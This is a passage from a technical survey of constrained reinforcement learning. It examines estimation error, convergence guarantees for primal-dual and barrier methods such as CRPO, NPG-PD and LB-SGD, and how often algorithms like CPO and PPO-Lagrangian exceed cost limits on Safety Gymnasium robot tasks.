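The algorithm adds the surrogate's predicted change to an estimate of the current cost return. In the P3O experiments with 1,000-step episodes, each batch contained 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the robot's cost return has a standard deviation of 20 across episodes, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{30}$, or about 3.7. A one-sided 95% margin is then about 6, so the measured cost return would have to be 19 or less to support a claim that the true one is at most 25.

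That margin applies to one estimate. A run of 10 million steps has about 333 such batches, and the margin would have to be about 13 to cover all of their estimates with 95% confidence, assuming the batch averages are roughly normal. Quadrupling the episodes per batch would halve both margins. Reusing episodes from earlier policies would also reduce the noise, but the estimate would then lag behind changes in the cost.

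Rare costs are harder to estimate. If a policy enters a forbidden state in 1% of episodes, a batch of 30 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no such episode. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would then be 9.5%, but the standard error calculated from the batch would be zero, which understates the uncertainty.

Smaller policy changes reduce the other errors but not this one. With $\xi=0.5$ and the robot's worst-state advantage of 0.05, the allowances are:

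| Source of error | Average TV of 0.07 | Average TV of 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| Current cost return, 30 episodes | 6 | 6 |
| Cost advantages, centred | 7 | 0.7 |
| Change in states visited | 69 | 6.9 |
| Total | 82 | 13.6 |

Independent errors from separate batches don't build up, because each update uses a new estimate of the cost. A persistent bias is more serious, because more data doesn't remove it. One common source of bias is how code handles the end of an episode.

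### Discounted bounds and episode limits

CPO's theory limits the discounted cost return, but many benchmarks limit the total cost of an episode. In P3O's PointGoal task, an episode has 1,000 steps, the cost limit is 25, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent collects cost at a steady rate, a total of 25 means 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted cost return of about 2.5. Code that compares the discounted return with 25 would therefore allow a total cost of about 250.

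Using the episode total for the current cost only partly solves the problem if the advantages are still discounted. If costs accrue at a steady rate, a predicted rise of 1 in the discounted return corresponds to a rise of about 10 in the episode total. OmniSafe's P3O code adds discounted cost advantages to a measured episode cost. For the 1,000-step task, multiplying the mean cost advantage by 1,000 would roughly predict the change in the episode total. The prediction is less accurate when most of the cost comes late in the episode, because the discounted advantages give distant costs little weight.

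The worst-case margin also changes, so CPO's margin of 70 does not apply to the total cost of an undiscounted episode. For an episode of $T$ steps, the same argument as for CPO gives a margin of $T(T-1)\,\epsilon_C$ times the largest average TV at any step. With $T=1{,}000$, an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.05 and an average TV of 0.07, this is about 3,500, although the total cost can't exceed 1,000.

### Underestimating and conservative critics

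Cutting episodes off can also make a cost critic too optimistic. P3O's pseudocode trains the critic on the discounted costs from each step to the end of the recorded episode. Suppose the robot has a steady cost of 0.25 per step, so the true value is 25 in every state. Near the end of a 1,000-step episode, few costs remain, so the training targets fall toward zero. If the robot's state doesn't include the time, the critic learns the average target over the episode, which is about 22.5, and underestimates by 2.5. With 100-step episodes, it would learn a value of only about 9.3. These are errors relative to the infinite-horizon cost return in CPO's theory. If the task really ends at the last step, the shorter sums are correct, but the critic needs the remaining time as an input.

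OmniSafe's buffer can add an estimated value for the last state, which corrects the targets if that estimate is accurate, but the default value is zero. Much of the bias in the steady-cost example is the same in every state, so centring would remove most of its effect on the predicted change. Using the critic's estimate as the current cost return would keep the full error of 2.5.

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates is a common precaution against overestimating reward, but it would be a mistake for cost. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller one is too low by 0.56 on average, and the larger one is too high by the same amount. Taking the larger one is more cautious, especially for rare actions, whose estimates are usually noisier. With a standard deviation of 3, the larger estimate is too high by 1.7 on average.

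Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent rejects proposed actions whose estimated failure probability is too high. Their bound on failures includes CPO's trust-region margin, plus a term for sampling error and minus a term for the overestimate. Yang and colleagues group this method with CPO because both use Taylor approximations to update the policy.

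The benefit of overestimating is easy to calculate. If the estimated mean cost advantage of the new policy exceeds the true one by $\Delta$, every policy that passes the cost test has a true surrogate cost of at most

$$b-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

For the robot, a $\Delta$ of 0.05 gives a safety margin of 5 units. As with cost shaping, this is far too small to cover the worst-case excess of 70.

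This benefit can disappear when code centres the advantages, because subtracting the batch mean removes any overestimate that is the same for every action. A conservative critic then helps only if it overestimates the actions that the update makes more likely. For example, suppose an action has a probability of 0.01, and the critic overestimates its cost advantage by 5 units but is accurate for all other actions. Doubling the action's probability adds 5 units to the predicted cost return. This protects against actions with little data, but it may also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

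### Estimation error in a limit on bad episodes

A limit on the probability of a high-cost episode can be more sensitive to estimation error than a limit on the mean cost. The bounds Tangri and Calliess prove for Canary, like those for CPO, don't account for this error. To predict whether a new policy meets the constraint $B\le0$, Canary separately estimates changes in the mean and the mean square of the cost return. The critic for the mean square needs the cost accumulated so far as an extra input, because the same new cost increases the square more when the total is already large.

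With a threshold of 25, a permitted probability of 5% and a mean of 20, an error of 0.1 in the predicted mean changes the computed $B$ by about 75 if the predicted mean square stays the same. Overestimating the mean by 0.1 makes the computed variance too small, which raises the largest standard deviation that satisfies the constraint from 1.15 to 2.3.

Tangri and Calliess point out that their constraint is conservative, so a policy that passes only because of estimation error may still meet the original limit on bad episodes. If cost returns were normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.3, they would exceed 25 in about 1.5% of episodes, well under the permitted 5%. Under the worst-case distribution with the same mean and variance, they would exceed 25 in about 17% of episodes.

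## Guarantees on averages, in the limit and with high probability

At the robot's usual settings, the per-update bounds allow almost any cost return, and estimation errors loosen them further. Other theorems cover a whole training run and bound either the average cost of many policies or the cost at which training settles. A few algorithms that take very small steps also have a high-probability bound on the cost of every policy.

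### What the multiplier alone guarantees

One bound on the average needs no assumption about how the policy changes. The usual multiplier update only replaces negative results with zero, so after the $k$-th policy has run, the new multiplier $\nu_{k+1}$ is never less than $\nu_k+\alpha(J_C(\pi_k)-b)$. Adding up $K$ of these inequalities gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-b\big)\le\frac{\nu_{K+1}-\nu_1}{\alpha K}$$

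Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0 and reaches 4 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01. The average cost return of those 1,000 policies is at most 25.4, regardless of which optimizer trained them.

The inequality fails if the code caps the multiplier and the cap takes effect, or updates the multiplier with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each step. The inequality applies to the measured cost used in the multiplier update. The standard error of 3.7 for a batch of 30 episodes shrinks to about 0.12 for the average over 1,000 batches.

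The inequality doesn't show that $\nu$ stays small. If the policy didn't respond to $\nu$ and its cost return stayed at 35, $\nu$ would reach 100 after 1,000 updates, and the bound would correctly allow an average excess of 10. A convergence theorem therefore has to show that the policy responds to $\nu$.

Most such theorems assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses it to bound the optimal multiplier by the largest possible return divided by that spare room. For example, if the cost limit is 25, a robot that stands still has a cost of 0 and so has 25 units to spare. If its reward return is between 0 and 100, the optimal multiplier is at most 100/25 = 4.

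### Convergence in the limit

The earliest guarantees for multiplier methods with general policies are asymptotic. Chow and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues developed well-known methods of this type, and Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, describe Tessler and colleagues' convergence result as asymptotic and local. Proofs of this kind usually make the policy learn faster than the multiplier. If $\alpha_k$ is the multiplier's step size and $\beta_k$ the policy's, the standard conditions are

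$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\beta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\alpha_k^2+\beta_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha_k}{\beta_k}\to0$$

For example, $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=1/k^{0.6}$ satisfy all three conditions. The infinite sums let the policy and multiplier move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise die out. Because the ratio goes to zero, the policy eventually has time to settle before the multiplier changes much. If the settled policy is over the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, so training can't converge there.

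The result is local because gradient ascent may settle at a policy that no small change improves. If the cost itself has a local minimum at 30, the robot can stay there however high the multiplier goes. A proof that the limit is safe has to rule out such minima.

These theorems also don't bound how long convergence takes. With $\alpha_k=1/k$, an excess of 1 unit raises the multiplier by about 0.69 between updates 1,000 and 2,000. The next rise of 0.69 takes another 2,000 updates, and the one after that 4,000. A robot that becomes faster late in training could therefore stay over its limit for a long time.

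### Rates for the average policy

Later work gives rates. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyze NPG-PD, which combines the multiplier update with a natural policy gradient step. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $H^{-1}$, as in CPO. For a softmax policy with a separate weight for every state and action, this step needs no matrix, because it has the closed form

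$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,[A(s,a)-\nu_kA_C(s,a)]\big)$$

Ding and colleagues prove that the reward gap and the constraint violation shrink toward zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. For more compact policies, the rate holds only up to an error due to what the policy class can't represent.

In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) report that the number of samples the softmax version needs is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted average error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. This version also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. A physical robot can't do this, because it can't start in mid-stride at an arbitrary speed, for example.

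Xu and colleagues avoid the multiplier altogether. Their algorithm, CRPO, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the current policy's reward and cost values.
2. If the estimated cost return is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, add the policy to a list and take one step that raises reward.
3. Otherwise, take one step that lowers cost and leave the policy off the list.

At the end, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from the list. For a softmax table and natural gradient steps, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected reward gap and the expected excess cost over this draw are both at most a constant times

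$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ updates, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 50 states and two actions, this is $10{,}000/\sqrt T$ for the robot, so an error of 5 units would take 4 million updates if the constant were 1. Each update also needs about $T$ steps of critic training.

Their neural-network theorem has the same dependence on $T$, which they contrast with a rate of $1/T^{1/4}$ for the constraint violation of the primal-dual method. However, it adds an error proportional to

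$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}}$$

where $m$ is the width of a two-layer network. Halving this error takes a network 256 times as wide. With a discount of 0.99 and a constant of 1, reducing it to 5 units would take a width of about $10^{34}$. The theorem shows that the error vanishes for infinitely wide networks, but it gives no useful figure for a real one.

The part of CRPO's proof that bounds cost is much simpler than the part that bounds reward. Every policy on the list passed a cost test, so its cost exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error. This argument doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it would also work for policies trained with PPO. For the robot, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,120 episodes per policy to estimate the costs of 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 5 units. Choosing one candidate first and then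 testing it requires only 738 fresh episodes.

CRPO still has to run the policies it excludes from its list of possible outputs. An excluded policy with a cost return of 60 never becomes the output, but the robot has already executed it. The theorem doesn't bound the costs of excluded policies.

### How violations cancel

Policies that alternate between cost returns of 15 and 35 meet the limit of 25 on average, although half of them exceed it by 10. An average guarantee does provide one usable policy, the mixture policy, in which the robot picks one of the stored policies at random before each episode. Its expected cost return is 25, but the robot still runs a policy with a cost return of 35 in half of its episodes and has to store every network in the mixture.

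Müller and colleagues separate two ways of adding up violations:

$$\text{weak: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-b\big),\qquad\text{strong: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-b\big)$$

After 1,000 alternating policies, the weak sum is 0 and the strong sum is 5,000. If a bound on the strong sum grows more slowly than $K$, the average excess goes to zero without cancellation. The same distinction applies to reward, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe policy and offset the low reward of an overly cautious one.

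The cancellation comes from the way the policy and the multiplier chase each other. Let $x$ be the excess cost and $y$ the multiplier's distance from its optimum, in suitable units. A simple model of their updates is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\alpha x_k$$

The pair $(x,y)$ circles the optimum, and its distance from the optimum grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ per update. With $\alpha=0.1$, one circle takes about 63 updates, and the distance doubles about every 139 updates. If each iteration updates the multiplier first and then uses its new value to update the policy, as in OmniSafe, the oscillation in this model persists but stays bounded. In both cases, the positive and negative excesses largely cancel over each circle.

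Müller and colleagues ran the standard primal-dual algorithm on a random problem with five states, five actions and five-step episodes, in which they made reward and safety conflict. The algorithm oscillated and kept violating its constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller.

### Convergence of the last policy

Regularization can damp the oscillations. Müller and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for staying random, and shrink the multiplier slightly at every update:

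$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ (1-\alpha\tau)\nu_k+\alpha(J_C(\pi_k)-b)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the regularization. If both variables in the simple model shrink by $1-\alpha\tau$ per update, their distance from the resting point changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{(1-\alpha\tau)^2+\alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, the factor is 0.985, so the oscillation halves about every 46 updates. The damping works only if $\alpha$ is small enough compared with $\tau$.

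The policy no longer settles at an exactly safe point. When a positive multiplier $\nu$ stops changing, the update gives $J_C(\pi)-b=\tau\nu$, so with a multiplier of 4 and a $\tau$ of 0.2, the robot settles 0.8 units over its limit. Reducing the excess requires a smaller $\tau$, which requires smaller steps and therefore more updates. Tightening the limit in advance can also remove the excess.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* applied this kind of regularization to a single constraint. Its algorithm, RPG-PD, keeps every action probability above a small minimum. According to Müller and colleagues, this requires solving a convex problem at each iteration. Ni and Kamgarpour report that RPG-PD needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ samples from a simulator to ensure that its last policy is safe.

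Müller and colleagues extend the result to several constraints and use a closed-form update. They assume exact values and a policy with a separate probability for each action in each state. They prove that after a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-10}$, the policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward and the policy violates no limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 1,024 times as many iterations.

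When the algorithm also has to learn the environment, the strong violation over $K$ episodes is at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$, with high probability. The bound on the average excess therefore falls only as $K^{-0.07}$, and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Even with a constant of 1, the theorem would allow 38% of the first million episodes to exceed the limit by 1 unit or more. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the standard algorithm has a better bound on the weak violation, proportional to $\sqrt K$, and that linear programming achieves this rate for the strong violation too. In their experiments, they chose the step size and regularization by hand because the theoretical values would have taken too many episodes to show a benefit.

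Their algorithm also explores optimistically. It raises its reward and safety estimates for rarely tried actions above those based on the data, so that the agent tries them. For the robot, this means underestimating the cost of unfamiliar movements, whereas a conservative critic overestimates cost. The strong bound allows for the early violations that result.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ in a comparable setting with separate entries for every state and action. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384.

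They also cover larger problems whose values have a known structure, such as being linear in a fixed set of features. The policy's log-probabilities must also be linear in fixed features, up to a normalizing term. At every update, those features must reproduce the critic's differences between actions in every state to within a fixed error. The critic must satisfy its own optimism and accuracy conditions with high probability. Deep networks learn their features during training, and nobody has a uniform error bound of this kind for them. According to Tran and colleagues, two other recent papers prove last-iterate convergence for general parameterized policies, but those proofs assume that gradient estimates lead to global progress and don't explicitly address exploration.

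### Keeping every policy safe with small steps

First-order methods can also keep each policy safe during training. Ni and Kamgarpour prove this for LB-SGD, an existing optimization algorithm that they adapt to reinforcement learning. Let $u(\theta)=b-J_C(\pi_\theta)$ be the unused part of the limit for a policy with weights $\theta$. LB-SGD maximizes

$$J(\pi_\theta)+\eta\log u(\theta)$$

whose gradient is $\nabla J-\frac{\eta}{u}\nabla J_C$. The factor $\eta/u$ plays the role of the multiplier, but it depends on the current cost and has no lag. With $\eta=1$, it is 0.2 when the robot's cost return is 20, and 10 when the cost return is 24.9.

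The barrier alone doesn't keep the robot safe, because a long step can jump over it. Each update therefore includes checks:

1. Run $n$ episodes with the current policy, and estimate its cost return and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. Use confidence intervals to compute a low estimate $\underline u$ of the unused limit and a high estimate $\bar s$ of how steeply cost changes along the step.
3. Take a plain gradient step whose length is at most

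$$\frac{\underline u}{\sqrt{M\underline u}+2\bar s}$$

or shorter if the curvature of the barrier objective requires it.

Here $M$ bounds the curvature of the true cost return. A step of length $\ell$ can raise the cost return by at most $\bar s\,\ell+\tfrac12M\ell^2$. Substituting the maximum length shows that this increase never exceeds half of $\underline u$. If the robot's cost return is 20 and the confidence intervals hold, the next policy's cost return is at most 22.5.

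This bound needs no surrogate, trust region or worst-state cost advantage. The curvature constant already accounts for changes in the states visited, because it applies to the true return as a function of the weights. Ni and Kamgarpour use

$$M=\frac{M_g^2+M_h}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $M_g$ and $M_h$ bound the first and second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities.

For $m$ constraints and $T$ updates, they prove that

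$$P\big(\text{every policy from }0\text{ to }T\text{ meets every limit}\big)\ \ge\ 1-mT\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the error probability used in the confidence bounds. For one constraint, 1,000 updates and an overall probability of 95%, $\delta$ has to be 0.00005. The required number of episodes grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so covering the whole run takes about 3.3 times as many episodes per update as covering one policy.

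The safety proof requires a known starting policy that is strictly under the limit, and the derivative bounds $M_g$ and $M_h$. It also requires that, close to the limit, a single change of the weights can lower every nearly violated cost at a minimum rate. Without this condition, the policies can come exponentially close to the limit, where safe steps would require extremely accurate estimates. The proof that reward approaches its optimum needs two more assumptions that the safety proof doesn't, on how well the policy explores and on what its class can represent.

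The steps are tiny. For the robot with a single weight for leaning, $M$ is 12,500. If the cost return is 20 and $\eta=1$, one update can change that weight by about 0.00022, ignoring sampling error. This raises the probability of leaning from 0.10 to 0.10002 and the cost return by 0.0007. A trust-region step at the usual radius would be about 2,100 times longer.

The proof also requires a number of episodes per update that, with one constraint, contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, which is $10^{28}$ at a discount of 0.99. These figures are worst cases. In a small gridworld, LB-SGD stayed safe with step sizes computed from samples, while two competing algorithms stayed safe with step sizes that Ni and Kamgarpour had tuned by hand.

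The total sample cost grows with $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a policy-gradient method that guarantees zero violation only on average, and describe the difference as the price of safe exploration. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ alone gives these comparisons:

| Algorithm and policy class | What the theorem says about cost | Samples needed when $\varepsilon$ halves |
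|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, softmax table | The average violation is at most of order $\varepsilon$ | 4 times as many |
| CRPO, neural softmax | The average violation is at most of order $\varepsilon$ | 64 times as many |
| RPG-PD, log-linear | The last policy has no violation | 16,384 times as many |
| LB-SGD, several smooth classes | With high probability, no policy has a violation | 64 times as many |

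Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, use the same idea for reward. They assume that the reward already reflects any danger and require that no update lowers the return. If $L$ bounds the curvature of the return, any change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights satisfies

$$J(\theta+\Delta\theta)-J(\theta)\ \ge\ \langle\Delta\theta,\nabla J(\theta)\rangle-\frac L2\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

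The first term is the predicted gain and the second is the most that curvature can take away. With an estimated gradient $\hat g$ from a batch of $N$ episodes, they choose

$$\text{step size}=\frac1{2L},\qquad N=\frac{4v^2}{\delta\,\|\hat g\|^2}$$

where $v^2$ bounds the variance of a gradient estimate from one episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the return then rises by at least $\|\hat g\|^2/8L$. The batch has to grow as training approaches an optimum, because the gradient shrinks and noise would otherwise dominate it.

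For the leaning robot, their formula gives $L=500{,}000$. If the estimated reward gradient is 9 and $\delta$ is 0.05, one update takes about 247,000 episodes and guarantees a gain of 0.00002 on a scale of 100. Applying the method to the negative of cost would keep the cost from rising, whereas LB-SGD lets the cost rise as long as it stays under its limit.

Both algorithms use only first-order gradients, so a per-policy guarantee doesn't require a matrix solve, but it does require steps short enough for the known curvature and batches large enough for the noise. In theory, the model-based guarantee of Vignola and colleagues may also require a very large number of sampled models, although far fewer were enough in practice.

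### Which assumptions PPO-Lagrangian breaks

PPO-Lagrangian resembles the algorithms in these theorems because it alternates between a policy and a multiplier. Its policy update differs in four ways:

| What PPO-Lagrangian does | What the proofs assume instead |
|---|---|
| Takes many steps on each batch | One policy step per evaluation of the current policy |
| Clips the ratio in a combined objective | A step along the gradient or natural gradient of the stated objective |
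| Uses Adam | A step with a prescribed direction and length |
| Estimates advantages with a neural critic | Exact values, observed returns, or a critic with a proven error bound |

Only the first step on a batch follows the true gradient, so later steps add an error that the confidence intervals of LB-SGD and of Papini and colleagues don't cover.

The convergence proofs also assume that the policy responds in proportion to the multiplier. Suppose leaning has a reward advantage of 0.9 and a cost advantage of 0.3. When $\nu$ rises from 10 to 100, the term $A-\nu A_C$ in the natural-gradient update goes from −2.1 to −29.1. OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian divides this term by $1+\nu$, which gives −0.19 and −0.29, so a multiplier ten times as large makes the term only 1.5 times as large. Clipping then removes the gradient once the probability ratio falls to 0.8. The policy may still respond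 well enough, but the proofs don't show that it does.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a weight can move by roughly the learning rate even when its gradient is small. At a learning rate of 0.0003, one such step exceeds LB-SGD's limit of 0.00022 for the leaning robot. The asymptotic proofs also require the policy to move faster than the multiplier. A learning-rate schedule can reverse this order if it reduces the policy's rate to zero while the multiplier's stays constant.

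The bound of Papini and colleagues holds for any change in the weights, including one made by Adam over several passes, so one could apply it to a finished PPO update, with cost in place of reward. This would require the curvature constant $L$ and either the true cost gradient or a confidence bound on it. For a deep network with unrestricted weights, there is usually no useful bound on $L$.

Errors in PPO-Lagrangian's neural critic can move the policy in the wrong direction, so none of the results on optimal reward apply. But OmniSafe updates the multiplier using the measured cost of episodes, not the critic's estimate. The inequality for the average cost therefore still holds after all four changes, up to sampling error, as long as the multiplier follows the plain update and no cap takes effect. Anyone with a training log can evaluate the inequality from the first and last multiplier, the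 step size and the number of updates.

The strong violation is harder to estimate from the same log, because noise no longer cancels. If every policy had a cost return of exactly 25 and each measurement had a standard error of 3.7, the measured excesses would still average about 1.5 units.

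## Measured constraint violations

Four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test the main constrained algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. In its velocity tasks, a robot such as the ant or the humanoid earns reward for running and incurs costs for running too fast. In its navigation tasks, such as PointGoal and CarButton, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs costs for entering unsafe areas. Three of the comparisons report their costs as numbers:

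| Algorithm that the paper introduces | Tasks | Cost limit per episode | Seeds | Training steps | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 8 | 25 | 5 | 10 million | Policy at the end of training |
| CSPO | 9 | 25 | 5 | 10 million | Last 100 of 500 epochs |
| SB-TRPO | 7 | 0 | 5 | 20 million | Last 50 episodes |

The fourth comparison, for IP3O, plots constraint costs as curves. Each comparison comes from a paper that introduces a competing algorithm, so none is an independent test.

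### Final costs at a limit of 25

All the constrained algorithms remove most of the cost. On the four velocity tasks that Milosevic and colleagues used to test C3PO, plain PPO ended with costs between 435 and 976, while CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O were all below 39. However, CPO's mean final cost still exceeded the limit of 25 on five of the eight test tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's on four and P3O's on two.

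How far the methods exceeded the limit depended heavily on the task. On CarButton, CPO ended at 33.5, PPO-Lagrangian at 39.2 and P3O at 40.9. C3PO, which is meant to approach the limit gradually from below, ended at 53.4 on CarButton and 37.9 on PointGoal.

*CSPO* reports similar results. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four of nine tasks, with a maximum cost of 30.5. CPO exceeded it on Hopper, CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal, with a maximum cost of 33.3. FOCOPS had costs of 30 to 31 on Swimmer, CarGoal and PointGoal, and CUP had a cost of 30.1 on PointButton. Only CSPO was under the limit on all nine tasks.

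CPO has the strongest theory of these methods, but it met the limit no more often than PPO-Lagrangian, which has no bound for a single update. *CSPO* cites an earlier study, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the original Safety Gym tasks, as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat second-order trust-region methods.

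With five seeds, a small difference from the cost limit is weak evidence that an algorithm meets or violates it. Milosevic and colleagues call an algorithm admissible on a task if its average final cost is below 25. CPO is inadmissible on the ant task, with a cost of 25.1 ± 11.3. If the 11.3 is a standard deviation across seeds, the standard error of the mean is about 5, so CPO's true average cost could be on either side of the limit.

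Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O on Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gymnasium, at a limit of 25. They report that FOCOPS earned more reward than IP3O on the ant and half-cheetah velocity tasks but had difficulty finding a policy that met the limit. On the Bullet tasks, most algorithms oscillated near the limit and did not find a consistently safe policy. IP3O had the fewest violations on the velocity and Bullet tasks, but it frequently violated the constraint on the navigation tasks, where Hazra and colleagues chose a weaker incentive to stay below the limit.

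### Final costs at a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero, for applications in which any cost means a catastrophic failure. They used the versions of the navigation tasks with the most hazards. The average costs at the end of training were:

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.98 | 22 | 3.9 | 48 | 11 |
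| Point Push | 5.8 | 27 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Car Push | 4.2 | 34 | 35 | 85 | 28 |
| Point Goal | 9.3 | 42 | 88 | 110 | 36 |
| Car Goal | 13 | 54 | 86 | 110 | 40 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.02 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

CPO had the lowest cost of the five methods on every task, but its average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient on Car Circle. The angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little to raise reward. They conclude that CPO spent much of its training in the recovery step.

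CPO's bounds do not cover that step, so its low costs in this comparison are evidence that lowering cost without regard to reward works. They provide little evidence about the bound on an ordinary update.

A cost limit of zero is also difficult for PPO-Lagrangian. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues note that the results then depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

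The averages don't show how bad the unsafe episodes are. On Point Goal, 86% of CPO's episodes had no cost. The average cost over all episodes was 9.3, so the other 14% must have averaged about 66.

Wagner and colleagues also ran the existing algorithms with a cost limit of 15. On the velocity tasks and Car Circle, costs rose in line with the new limit, but rewards did not improve much. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly got worse.

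### The same algorithm in different papers

An algorithm can meet the limit in one paper and miss it in another. The 2020 FOCOPS paper and the 2022 CUP paper both report costs for velocity tasks with the same limits:

| Task and limit | Algorithm | FOCOPS paper | CUP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | CPO | 100.3 | 120.8 |
| Hopper, 83 | FOCOPS | 81.8 | 102.3 |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | PPO-Lagrangian | 24.7 | 54.9 |

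The FOCOPS paper reports that CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded their cost limits by at most 0.2, if at all. The CUP paper reports that CPO exceeded its limit by 17%, FOCOPS by 23%, and PPO-Lagrangian by more than 100%. Authors have a reason to tune their own algorithm most carefully, which could explain why FOCOPS did better in the FOCOPS paper. It doesn't explain why CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also did better there, because neither paper introduced them.

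The newer comparisons give a better idea of the possible causes, because their setups are closer. C3PO's tests and CSPO's tests used the same limit, number of seeds and number of training steps. On five of the tasks they share, the costs were:

| Task | CPO, C3PO's tests | CPO, CSPO's tests | PPO-Lagrangian, C3PO's tests | PPO-Lagrangian, CSPO's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25.1 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
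| Humanoid | 16.2 | 18.3 | 12.7 | 25.5 |
| Hopper | 25.7 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| CarButton | 33.5 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 25.8 |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 22.0 |

The two results differ by 2.3 on average for CPO and by 9.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

Part of this difference probably comes from which policies each paper measures. Milosevic and colleagues report the cost at the end of training, whereas *CSPO* averages it over the last 100 epochs, or 2 million steps. If the multiplier makes the cost oscillate, the final policy may be at a peak or a trough, and a long average removes most of this variation.

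The type of average also affects the reported cost. *CSPO* reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If four seeds have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 100, the ordinary mean is 36 and the interquartile mean is 20. In C3PO's tests, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarButton was 39.2 ± 41.1, so a few high-cost runs may have raised the mean. An interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but it can leave out the high-cost runs that matter for safety.

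Multiplier settings are another likely cause of the differences between papers. In an experiment in *CSPO*, PPO-Lagrangian was sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it has neither setting, which may be why its results vary less between papers.

These causes don't explain every disagreement. CPPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian with a controller that damps the multiplier's oscillations, had a cost of 23.8 on CarButton in *C3PO*'s tests and 32.7 in *CSPO*'s. If a few bad runs caused the difference, *CSPO*'s figure should have been lower, because it left out outliers. Hazra and colleagues reported that FOCOPS struggled to meet the limit on the half-cheetah task, but *CSPO* reported a cost of 20.3, although both comparisons used OmniSafe.

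Uneven tuning can also favor a new algorithm. Hazra and colleagues used a different value of their safety parameter for each of the three groups of tasks. *CSPO* used one value of its main parameter for velocity tasks and another for navigation tasks, but kept P3O's penalty factor at 20 throughout. *CSPO* also tested an automatic rule for choosing its parameter, which met the limit about as well but did not consistently improve reward.

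### Violations during training

Of the four comparisons, *CSPO* has the most detailed figures on violations during training. It counts how often the average episode cost of an epoch was over the limit, and how many epochs each violation lasted. These figures cover multiplier and first-order methods but not CPO or P3O. Each cell below gives the number of epochs over the limit and then the mean recovery time in epochs:

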